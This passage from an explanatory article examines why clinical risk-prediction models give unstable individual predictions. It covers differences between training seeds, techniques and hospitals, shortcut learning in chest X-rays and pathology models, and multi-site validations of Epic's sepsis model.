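| Logistic, exact | 5,000 | 0.081 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Logistic, stochastic | 5,000 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 13% | 10% |
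| Two-layer network | 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 16% | 7% |

With 500 training patients, the network's predicted risks for a typical patient in this group spanned 49 percentage points, nearly twice the range of the exact logistic regression. The flip rates differ much less because these patients are so close to the threshold that even small changes in predicted risk can move them across it.

Miller and Blume write that, for flexible networks, the seed alone causes instability "comparable in magnitude" to that caused by new training data. Their results only partly support this. When only the seed changes, the network's width is 28% of its width with new data if there are 500 training patients, and 60% if there are 5,000. Variance is roughly proportional to the square of the width, so the seed produces about 8% as much variance as new data with 500 patients and about 36% with 5,000.

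The ratio rises because more data reduces the new-data width much more than the seed-only width. A tenfold increase in patients cut the network's new-data width by a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten, as sampling theory predicts. It cut the seed-only width by only about a third. The seed may therefore matter relatively more for models trained on very large datasets, although two training-set sizes are too few to establish a trend.

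With 5,000 patients, stochastic logistic regression, a simple model, was more sensitive to the seed than the neural network was. This complicates the paper's explanation that flexible models are less stable. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so the variation must come from the fitting method stopping at slightly different points near it. A developer can eliminate that variation by fitting the model exactly, but no equivalent method exists for a neural network.

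When only the random seed changed, the highest flip rate for any network and risk group was 11%, and it was under 1% for patients with true risks below 30% or above 70%. Miller and Blume therefore overstate the effect when they argue that the random start of training can determine whether a patient qualifies for treatment as much as the patient's clinical data does.

### When instability changes a decision

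A wide interval does not always change what happens to a patient. In the simulation, the network trained on 500 patients had an interval width of 0.41 for people with a true risk of 20% to 30%. Its flip rate for them was only 2%, because few of their predictions reached 53%.

Miller and Blume trained models on samples from the GUSTO-I heart attack data and used a threshold of about 7%, close to the overall death rate. The networks' predictions again varied much more than those of logistic regression, and they varied most for the patients at highest risk. But much of this variation changed no decisions, because a patient whose predicted risk of death moves between 25% and 60% is above 7% either way. Similarly, in *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, the central 95% of refitted predictions for a child with a predicted risk of 20% ran from 10% to 30%, all above the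 model's 8% threshold for high risk.

Some changes of decision also do the patient little harm. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted model gives him 5.1%, but the average over its refitted versions is 4.7%, so the recommendation reverses. Both figures are very near his threshold, which is by definition the risk at which he has no preference between having a biopsy and not having one. A reversal does more harm when the patient's risk is far from the threshold, and hospitals should worry most about these cases. In the heart attack model fitted to 500 patients, some people with an original risk of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below a 10% threshold under another version of the model.

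Instability among high-risk patients matters when a hospital ranks patients. If it has room for only the 20 patients at greatest risk, its effective threshold is a high predicted risk, where the GUSTO-I networks were least stable. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, retrained one model repeatedly on the same data and found significantly different orderings of the high-risk patients. The random seed could therefore affect who receives scarce care.

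Patients and families may also act on the number. Riley and colleagues (2025) quote a person whose relative had Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer. The consultant had spoken of a "70% chance of survival", and the person wrote that knowing how uncertain this figure was might have changed the treatment.

### Different techniques on the same patients

The choice of technique can also change an individual patient's predicted risk, even when the techniques have similar AUCs. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five techniques for predicting deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. All five used the same six predictors and data from 6,087 patients with suspected clots, of whom 19% had one. AUCs ranged only from 0.81 to 0.84, but for one patient, a random forest gave a risk of 3% and a neural network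 37%. Both figures are above the usual 2% threshold, so the decision would have been the same.

For patient 195, ordinary logistic regression gave a risk of 1.1%, a neural network 1.2%, and ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, 2.8%. All three techniques had an AUC of 0.84, but only ridge regression put this patient above the 2% threshold.

| Technique | Sensitivity | Specificity |
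|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 31% |
| Ridge regression | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 82% | 75% |

The ridge model flagged every patient in the study, so its flag on patient 195 gives a doctor no information. The network's probabilities were too low near the 2% threshold, where the decision is made. About 5% of the patients it put below 2% had a clot, even though the paper describes its calibration as good. Yusufujiang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between techniques to poor calibration, and these figures suggest that it explains a large part of the disagreement at the threshold. This result is less worrying than Ann and Ben's case because a developer who checked calibration near 2% would find the fault, whereas no such check can distinguish the two models in that case.

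*Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* (Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho, 2026) provides a better estimate of how many patients are affected. It compares five algorithms trained to predict death in hospital, using records of 4,377 covid-19 patients from five hospitals in Brazil. The AUCs were all 0.85 or 0.86, but the risks predicted by one algorithm explained only 56% to 80% of the variance in those predicted by another. All five algorithms were right about 66.5% of the test patients. They were also all wrong about 11.5%, so agreement between models does not make a prediction correct. For the remaining 22%, whether the prediction was right depended on the algorithm.

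Neither study shows how much of the disagreement came from the technique and how much from chance in training, because neither retrained its models repeatedly. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, repeatedly retrained models for ovarian tumours. They devised 594 ways of building a model, varying the technique, the definition and handling of the measurements, and which of three European hospitals supplied the training patients. They trained each on 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 women. To get large enough samples, they generated artificial patients from real records. The last column of the table gives the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether a woman's risk reached 10%.

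| What varied | Training patients | Average width | Models disagreeing with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Sample, method and hospital | 400 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Sample, method and hospital | 10,000 | 0.39 | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated the instability due to sampling but hardly reduced the rest. A developer who follows Riley and Collins's procedure on a large dataset could therefore get a narrow interval that misses the remaining instability, because every refitted model uses the same method and source of patients. The larger figures may overstate the problem, though, because a careful developer would have rejected some of the models that make the interval so wide. With 10,000 training patients, the average AUC was 0.93, but individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some were of no use for decisions at the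 10% threshold.

### Whether a patient has one true risk

These differences are errors only if each patient has a correct risk that the models miss. In a simulation each patient does, because the researchers choose it. A real patient either dies within the year or does not, and nobody can repeat the year to see how often each happens. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that such a probability cannot be measured directly.

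A patient's individual risk is usually estimated from how often the outcome occurs in a group. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. One can find other people who share some of Sam's characteristics and count how many died, but the answer depends on which characteristics one chooses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Objective consequentialism and the plurality of chances* gives a medical case in which one drug works better among women, another works better among white people, and a white woman must choose between them. Looking at narrower groups may not help her, because the better drug can also differ between the two narrowest groups with enough data.

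Some people hold that each patient nonetheless has a real physical chance of the outcome, which group frequencies approximate. *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism* objects that a heart attack may be the result of a deterministic process, in which case the patient's true risk was always 0 or 100% and any figure in between only reflects what the doctor does not know. Valid methods that use different risk factors often disagree about the same person, and *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) argues that this may be because the person has no unique risk to discover. Barreñada and colleagues also hold that truly individual risks do not exist.

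If they are right, some disagreement between models is not a mistake. A model that uses age and blood pressure may give Sam a 10% risk, and one that uses age and smoking may give him 20%. Both can be correct because they describe different groups of patients. But most of the instability in this section is between models that differ only in their seed or training sample. These models use the same predictors and describe the same population, so they all estimate how often the outcome occurs in the same group. If one gives 20% and another 60%, at least one is wrong about that group, whether or not Sam has a risk of his own.

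When two models disagree, researchers can sometimes check which is more accurate. In the thrombosis study, five of the six predictors have only two possible values. They form 32 combinations, with about 190 patients in each on average, so researchers could count the clots in each group. With dozens of predictors, hardly any two patients match, but researchers can still collect the patients about whom two models disagree most. Suppose that for 200 such patients one model predicts an average risk of 40% and the other 15%. If 32 of them (16%) have the event, the first model was badly wrong about these patients as a group.

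Researchers also disagree about how stable a model needs to be in practice. Barreñada and colleagues argue that improving outcomes for the population is enough to justify using a model, even if an equally useful model would select different people for treatment. Riley and colleagues (2023) accept that giving statins to everyone with a predicted ten-year risk of heart disease above 10% could reduce heart disease in the UK despite unstable predictions. They still want developers to aim for stability at the individual level, because most consultations are meant to help the individual patient. Both positions are reasonable, but the first depends on evidence that the model improves outcomes, which a good AUC does not provide.

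Riley and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers calculate an uncertainty interval for each patient's predicted risk, so that doctors and regulators can see how reliable the prediction is. Opponents reply that a risk of 30% already expresses uncertainty, since nobody knows whether the patient will be among the 30 in 100 who have the event. They add that an interval around that risk may only confuse or worry people. Riley and colleagues concede that doctors should not always pass the interval on to patients.

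## Why a fixed model performs differently across hospitals and years

Keeping a model's weights fixed avoids the variation that comes from retraining, so the model gives practically the same score each time it assesses the same scan or health record. But its performance also depends on which patients it assesses, how the hospital records their condition, and who counts as having the disease, all of which differ between hospitals and change over time.

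### Types of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. If *X* is the input and *Y* the correct label, we can write their joint distribution in two ways:

*P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)*

Here *P(Y | X)* is the probability of disease for patients with a given input, and *P(X | Y)* is the distribution of inputs among patients with the disease, or among those without it. Most types of shift are defined by which part changes. Imaging also requires *Z*, the patient's actual anatomy, because a scan is only a record of it.

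| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *P(X)* | *P(Y \| X)* | A hospital has older patients, but the risk at each age is the same |
| Prevalence shift | *P(Y)* | *P(X \| Y)* | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | *P(Y \| X)* | Possibly *P(X)* | A new treatment lowers the death rate among patients with the same test results |
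| Acquisition shift | *P(X \| Z)* | *P(Z, Y)* | A new scanner produces brighter images of the same organs |

Most real changes combine several of these. When a hospital opens a cancer clinic, for example, its patients become older on average and more likely to have cancer, and it may also buy a new scanner.

The type of shift affects which measures of performance change. Under a pure covariate shift, a model whose predicted risks were correct for every kind of patient remains correct, but its AUC can fall. Suppose a model uses only age and correctly assigns younger patients a 5% risk and older patients a 25% risk. At a hospital where half the patients are older, its AUC is about 0.70. At a hospital where 95% are older, its AUC is 0.53, barely better than chance, because nearly everyone has the same score.

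### Disease frequency and predictive value

A pure prevalence shift changes positive predictive value and calibration but leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUC the same. The table shows the results of applying a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital where 10% have the disease | Hospital where 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
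| Correctly flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170 (47%) | 8 of 107 (7.5%) |

The model is identical in both columns, but about half of the patients it flags at the first hospital have the disease, compared with one in 13 at the second.

The model's probabilities also become wrong. If *π* is the old frequency of the disease and *π′* the new one, Bayes' rule gives the correct odds for a patient:

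*new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]*

A patient whom the model correctly gives a 30% risk at the first hospital would have a risk of about 4% at the second. This simple correction works only if the disease's frequency is all that has changed. Hospitals where the disease is more common often have sicker patients, and advanced disease is usually easier to detect than early disease, so sensitivity may also differ.

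### Habits of testing and diagnosis

A health record reflects what staff did as well as how ill the patient was. For example, the kidney injury model described earlier depended on when staff ordered blood tests. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at two German hospitals. Before training, it removed inputs that usually appear only after a doctor suspects the condition, as well as unrelated laboratory tests that staff order only for high-risk patients. A model trained with such inputs might do well at its original hospital but would overestimate risk at a hospital that gives everyone the same tests.

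The definition of a diagnosis can change too. At one of the German hospitals, a centre for heart disease and diabetes, recorded delirium became more common while staff were making extensive efforts to recognise it. Some of the increase was probably delirium that would previously have gone unrecorded. The researchers therefore discarded that hospital's records from before 2017, since a model trained on them would have learned to treat some delirious patients as healthy.

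### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Differences between hospitals reduce a model's performance most when the model has learned to use them as shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being signs of the disease. The classic demonstration is by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new X-rays from both and from Indiana University's network. For each test, they chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of about 95%.

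| Test images | Frequency of pneumonia | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 10.3% | 0.931 | 28% |
| Mount Sinai only | 34.2% | 0.805 | 49% |
| NIH only | 1.2% | 0.733 | 1.5% |
| Indiana | 1.0% | 0.815 | 1.3% |

The AUC for the two training hospitals combined is much higher than for either alone. In roughly three-quarters of the patient pairs used to calculate the combined AUC, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from the NIH. A model can therefore rank most pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

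The frequencies differed partly because the patients differed. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also used a looser standard than was used at the other two institutions, counting an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

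A second network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

A network can recognise the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia model did so. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of these cases between the two hospitals varied.

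| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on new patients from the same two hospitals. This is strong evidence that the model used the shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut harmed performance at Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals in the last column overlap.

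The model ranked patients at the new hospital, Indiana, at least as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital. The often-quoted fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 is misleading because the 0.931 was inflated, which a developer would have noticed by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital. Models trained at only one of the two hospitals did get worse at the other, with AUCs 0.055 and 0.085 lower than on new patients from their own hospital.

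Shortcuts can also arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used scanners from another manufacturer. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% compared with 33%), so a model could use this difference to help predict it. Other shortcuts exist at every hospital. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that learned to detect the tube could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

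### Centre signatures in pathology models

Tissue slides also carry signatures of the institutions that supplied them. Laboratories freeze tissue or fix it in formalin, stain it for different lengths of time, and scan it on different machines. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise which institution had supplied a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Average AUCs for six cancers ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Networks given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so most of the signature probably came from the laboratory rather than the patients. Standardising the slides' colours made the institutions harder to recognise, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

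The same team then trained models to predict 58 features, such as mutations and tumour stage. When slides from one institution could appear in both the training and the test data, the AUC was on average 0.069 higher than when each institution's slides were all in one or the other. Of the 56 features that seemed predictable in the first kind of test, 20 were no longer significantly predictable in the second.

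Developers now usually build pathology tools on a foundation model, a large network pretrained on unlabelled tissue images. It turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a simpler model uses to make a diagnosis. Pretraining on slides from many hospitals may not remove the signatures left by each hospital's stains and scanners. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining rewards a network for capturing any recurring difference between images, and stains and scanners produce such differences.

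De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. Their "robustness index" compares how often these neighbours share the patch's cancer type with how often they share its centre:

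*index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre*

Both counts cover all patches. If 30 of a typical patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest of the well-known models, at 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy.

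The centre also influenced diagnostic errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its neighbours, then examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. If the centre had no effect, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

Kömen and colleagues extended this work to 20 models, 28 types of tissue or disease and 34 centres. They changed the index, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale. The new version ignores neighbours that share both the patch's biology and its centre, since these do not show which of the two made them similar:

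*index = A / (A + B)*

The score compares two groups of neighbours: those with the same biology from a different centre, and those with different biology from the same centre. It is the first group's share of the two combined, so 0.5 means that the groups are equally common. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. The worst model had slightly more neighbours in the second group, and the best had about seven in the first group for each one in the second. Models trained on more data tended to score higher.

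The scores behind these averages differ widely between datasets. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that Phikon-v2 scored 0.77 on one of the three datasets but 0.02 on lymph-node slides from five Dutch centres. The embeddings of slides from the three centres that shared a scanner model clustered together, while each of the other two centres had its own cluster, which suggests that the scanner accounted for much of the signature. Further training raised the average score of ten foundation models from 0.72 to 0.87, so the signatures are not inevitable in such models.

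The index also has a technical weakness, because it ignores any patch whose examined neighbours include neither the same tissue from another centre nor different tissue from the same centre. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10% to 46% of the lymph-node patches contributed to a model's score. They devised a measure that covers every patch by comparing its distance to the nearest patches of each type. In all 20 pathology models they tested, some patches were closer to different tissue from the same centre than to the same tissue from elsewhere, and the share of such patches ranged from 9% to 99%.

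A centre signature in the embeddings does not always make a diagnostic tool fail. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven foundation models on nine prostate biopsies, all from one institution. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, produced embeddings that made it easiest to tell which slide a patch came from, but it also graded cancer most accurately on slides left out of training. Nine slides are too few for a firm conclusion, but embeddings can evidently contain information about both the source slide and the cancer grade. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found some foundation models encouragingly robust to controlled changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve pathology foundation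 models were more robust to altered images than older networks were.

The danger is greatest when the centre is also linked to the diagnosis in the final classifier's training data, as in the chest X-ray study. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in Kömen and colleagues' study, describes a classifier that confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

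### A software upgrade in breast screening

A change of equipment can make a model perform worse even if the model has learned no shortcut. Researchers in Scotland tested Mia, a commercial program that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, on 55,916 examinations from a regional screening service. The examinations were done between April 2016 and March 2019 on five X-ray machines of the same make and model. Mia's developer had trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines, including this manufacturer's, but had never evaluated it on this model.

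Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the developer's preset threshold of 0.1117, on a scale from 0 to 1, it would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service recalled.

The researchers then gave the developer some of the data so that it could choose a threshold for this site. With the first new threshold, 0.2938, the recall rate jumped at four of the machines, on a different date for each. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software. Monthly recall rates roughly tripled, from 8–13% with the old software to 24–39% with the new. Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's sensitivity and specificity barely changed. The staggered dates make the upgrade a convincing cause, since a change in the women attending would not have reached each machine on the day of its upgrade.

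The upgrade explains only part of the original 47.7% recall rate. About 18% of the examinations took place after it, so even if Mia recalled all of those women, it must also have recalled at least 36% of the women examined before. The preset threshold was therefore already wrong for these machines before the upgrade.

The developer finally set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The table shows results for the 45,444 examinations not used to choose these thresholds.

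| | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, of 303 found by screening | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 (98%) | 1.4% |
| Mia, new thresholds | 13.0% | 277 (91%) | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 (86%) | 10.7% |

The new thresholds would have spared about 16,000 women a recall, but Mia would have flagged 21 fewer cancers. Its recall rate was still above the 9% that UK standards allow for a full screening process with two readers. But Mia also flagged 47 of 138 cancers that screening had missed and that were found before the next round. The study covered only one AI program and one screening service, so it cannot show how often upgrades have such effects.

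### Why ranking can survive when a threshold fails

Raising every woman's score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged, just as dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 does. But the higher scores put more women above a fixed threshold. If the scores of healthy women follow a bell curve and 10% of those scores lie above the threshold, adding three-quarters of a standard deviation to every score would put about 30% above it, a threefold increase like the one in Scotland.

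More generally, suppose a shift turns each score *s* into *g(s)*, where *g* keeps the scores in the same order. The AUC is unchanged, and moving the threshold from *t* to *g(t)* restores the original decisions. A pure prevalence shift also keeps the patients in the same order, but it changes the correct probability for each score. Recalibration can repair both kinds of shift, but it cannot correct the order of the patients when a shift, such as the loss of a shortcut, changes some patients' scores more than others'.

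The Scottish researchers calculated one AUC for both software versions together, so their results do not show whether Mia ranked women equally well after the upgrade. The German study allows a more direct comparison because it reports results for each year. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital and tested it on patients from later years. The table shows the 2018 and 2021 results at the first hospital, a community hospital.

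| Condition | Patients with the condition | AUC | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 14.6% → 17.6% | 0.905 → 0.907 | 22.4% → 26.6% |
| Delirium | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.976 → 0.962 | 10.8% → 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 1.7% → 1.7% | 0.963 → 0.956 | 11.9% → 17.2% |

None of the AUCs at either hospital differed significantly between years, even during the covid-19 pandemic, but the alerts became less useful. Even if the sepsis model had caught every case, at most 14% of its alerts would have been correct in 2018 and at most 10% in 2021. The AUCs may also be higher than they would be in practice, because the authors tested the models at discharge, when the records were complete.

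The authors think the extra alerts probably came from patients' records growing longer, which gave the models more observations. This cannot be the whole explanation, since records also grew at the heart and diabetes centre, where alert rates stayed stable.

Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The researchers suggest that the labels may explain the difference. They identified sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes that staff entered at discharge, and coding habits can change. For kidney injury, they used fixed criteria based largely on laboratory results. They did not test this explanation directly, but they did rule out a simpler one, that the sepsis and delirium data were sparser or the conditions rarer. Making the kidney data equally sparse, or kidney injury equally rare, did not produce a similar shift.

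A model's AUC can also change. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the dataset used to develop it and 0.67 on a second dataset, from the same institution, that ran almost a year longer. The two periods overlapped, so time may not be the only reason for the difference.

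The German authors conclude that their models remained equally useful, because the "net benefit" did not differ significantly between years. This measure subtracts a penalty for false alerts from the share of patients correctly flagged:

*net benefit = correct alerts / N − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)*

The sepsis model's decision threshold at the community hospital was 2.67%, which means 36 false alerts count as much as one missed case. Between 2018 and 2021, the model produced about 53 more alerts per 1,000 patients, nearly all of them false. By this weighting, the extra false alerts do only as much harm as missing one or two of the roughly 17 sepsis cases among those patients. This weighting is reasonable if staff can check an alert in a few seconds, but not if frequent false alerts lead them to ignore the correct ones.

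## How large the differences between hospitals are

Researchers can estimate how much a model's performance is likely to change between hospitals by testing it at several of them and subtracting the differences that chance alone would produce.

### Separating real differences from chance

The standard method is a random-effects model, which treats the hospitals in a study as a sample from a larger population of hospitals. Alizadehasl, Abdi Bastami and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, use one to combine results on patients who receive a new heart valve through a catheter. Applied to hospitals, it is

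*y_i = μ + u_i + e_i*

where *y_i* is the measured AUC at hospital *i*, *μ* is the average true AUC over all hospitals of this kind, *u_i* is how far this hospital's true AUC lies from that average, and *e_i* is sampling error. It is a shorter version of the five-part score, with no term for the training run because every hospital uses the same trained model.

The standard deviation of the *u_i* is the between-hospital standard deviation, written *τ*. Researchers estimate it by comparing the spread of the measured AUCs to the spread that sampling error alone would produce. Suppose the AUCs at 25 hospitals have a standard deviation of 0.054, and the sampling error at each hospital has a standard deviation of 0.02. Variances add, so *τ*² is about 0.054² − 0.02² = 0.0025, and *τ* is about 0.05. If the sampling error also had a standard deviation of 0.054, the estimate of *τ* would be close to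 zero, and the hospitals might not differ at all.

Suppose also that the pooled AUC is 0.78, with a standard error of 0.01. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.78 ± 1.96 × 0.01, or 0.76 to 0.80. The prediction interval, which is the range in which the true AUC at a new hospital should fall, is

*μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)*

where *SE* is the standard error and *t* is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many hospitals. With *t* = 1.96, the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.88, five times as wide as the confidence interval. Testing more hospitals would narrow the confidence interval further but would hardly change the prediction interval, because the hospitals really do differ. With few hospitals, *τ* itself is uncertain and *t* has to be larger. It is 2.3 for ten hospitals and 4.3 for four.

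Many reviews instead report *I*², the share of the variation in measured results that sampling error does not explain. A high *I*² is easy to misread as a large difference between hospitals. For example, *I*² is 99% if true AUCs differ between hospitals by a standard deviation of 0.005, which is too small for any doctor to notice, and each hospital tests so many patients that the sampling error is 0.0005.

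### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells health record software, released a regression model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

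Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a decision threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of the hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's objection that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases. It could not have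 raised the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, offers a better explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

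*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes another Michigan study, which tested the same model on 77,000 patients and showed how much the timing matters.

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before staff ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

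The model, the hospital and the patients are the same in every row. The lower figures are more relevant to doctors, who gain little from an alert about a patient they already suspect of having sepsis. Because the method of measurement can change the AUC by 0.34 at one hospital, the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's 0.63 is a poor measure of how much performance differs between hospitals.

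### The same test at nine hospitals

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applying one method to more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022 at nine hospitals in the same network. Lyons reported grants from the US National Institutes of Health and the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation during the work, and none of the authors reported funding from Epic. Patel and colleagues later obtained the results for each hospital.

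| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

These differences are not due to chance, because the standard deviation between hospitals is about 0.07, while even the least precise of the nine AUCs has a confidence interval of only about ±0.015. The average AUC is 0.65. By the formula above, the AUC at a tenth hospital of this kind should fall between 0.48 and 0.83, so the model could be nearly useless there or fairly good. The AUCs at all nine hospitals were below Epic's reported range.

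The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill. The table only weakly supports the link between sepsis frequency and performance. The correlation between sepsis frequency and AUC is −0.80 across all nine hospitals but only −0.21 without hospitals A and B, which may differ from the others in many ways.

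### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had done so using their past patients. The researchers, who work at universities and health systems, not at Epic, collected the scores as the model produced them in routine use and applied the same definition of sepsis at every site.

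| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median stay, all patients | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

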